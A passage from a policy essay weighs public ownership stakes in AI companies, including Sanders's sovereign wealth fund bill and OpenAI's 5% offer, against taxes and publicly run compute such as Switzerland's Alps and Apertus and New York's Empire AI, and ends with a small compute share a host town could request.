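Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would avoid that problem by taking half of every class of share. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) share the senator's goals of spreading the wealth and giving the public influence over AI, but they think this would make a different problem worse. A government that owns AI shares gains whenever the companies become more valuable. If the chipmaker Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public's stake would double too, so the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell chips as much as any private investor would. Officials might then relax safety rules, tolerate the mistreatment of workers, or protect the companies from competitors.

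Some critics suspect that AI executives are open to giving up shares because they expect to get back more in favourable policy. As evidence, they note that Norway's oil holdings have not made oil companies greener, and that American public pension funds put returns before the public interest.

Sanders replies that votes and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens", and his bill would require the fund's directors to consider safety and workers. Defenders can also point out that the government already profits from AI through its 21% tax on company profits. A 5% stake would raise its share of those profits to only about 25%, which would hardly change its incentives, but a 50% stake would raise it to about 60%. The objection is therefore much stronger against Sanders's plan than against OpenAI's offer, although OpenAI's 5% would bring very little control.

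The Norwegian example is weaker than it looks, because Norway's government would depend heavily on oil even if its fund owned no oil shares. It taxes profits from its oil fields at 78%, owns part of many fields directly, and holds two-thirds of the oil company Equinor outside the fund. Taxes could also create this kind of dependence under the alternative that Nathan Sanders and Schneier prefer, which starts with measures such as Senator Warren's proposed levy on the energy that data centres use. A government that relies on such a tax also gains when companies build more data centres. The incentive is narrower, though, because the revenue depends on electricity use and would not rise with every increase in share prices.

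A 2016 study by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned facilities, including power plants and water utilities, that had to obey the same American environmental laws. The public ones broke the laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Governments owned and ran those facilities outright, so a minority stake probably has a smaller effect. But a town that held shares in a data centre and also enforced noise limits on it would still be tempted to be lenient.

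### Computers that the public runs

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would pair the tax with a "public option", meaning AI models that public institutions build and run. Private companies could continue, but they would have to be at least as good or as trustworthy to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a language model that researchers at Swiss public universities released in September 2025. They concede that it does not seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance. Its advantages are that it respects copyright and is open, so anyone can download it and inspect its training data.

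The developers trained Apertus on Alps, a supercomputer that belongs to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, part of the public university ETH Zurich. Scientists apply for time on the machine and expert reviewers judge their proposals, while the national weather service uses part of it for forecasts. Swiss citizens own Alps only indirectly and do not vote on what it runs. But public employees who answer to public institutions make those decisions, and they could choose to publish everything, which commercial developers rarely do.

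Empire AI is a New York state programme that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in 2024. The state and private donors pay for computers at the University at Buffalo. Researchers at the member universities and institutes share the computers, but living in Buffalo does not give residents a claim on them.

| Computer | AI chips | Who decides what it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Empire AI's second machine, announced in 2025 | 288 | Member universities and research institutes |
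| Alps | About 10,750 | The Swiss centre, after scientific review |
| The 300-megawatt campus | About 150,000 | The tenant and its customers |

The campus would also have newer and faster chips than Alps, which widens the gap further. Apertus's developers estimate that training the larger version took about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, an amount the campus's computers could use in 17 hours.

These machines cost the public money and pay no dividend, but public institutions can use them to build the models they choose and study AI without a company's permission. That may help governments write better rules for commercial models, but it gives them no direct control over those models.

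A host community could ask for a small version of this. Five percent of the campus's computing would be about 7,500 chips, nearly twice as many as were used to train Apertus. The tenant would never give that much away, since the chips would cost it about $525 million, while a 5% stake in the building pays $4.8 million a year. A more realistic request is 0.1%, or about 150 chips, which would cost the tenant around $10 million and could easily run an open model for the town's schools, library and offices. The town would choose the model and set the rules for its own use of it, but would have no say over the rest of the campus.
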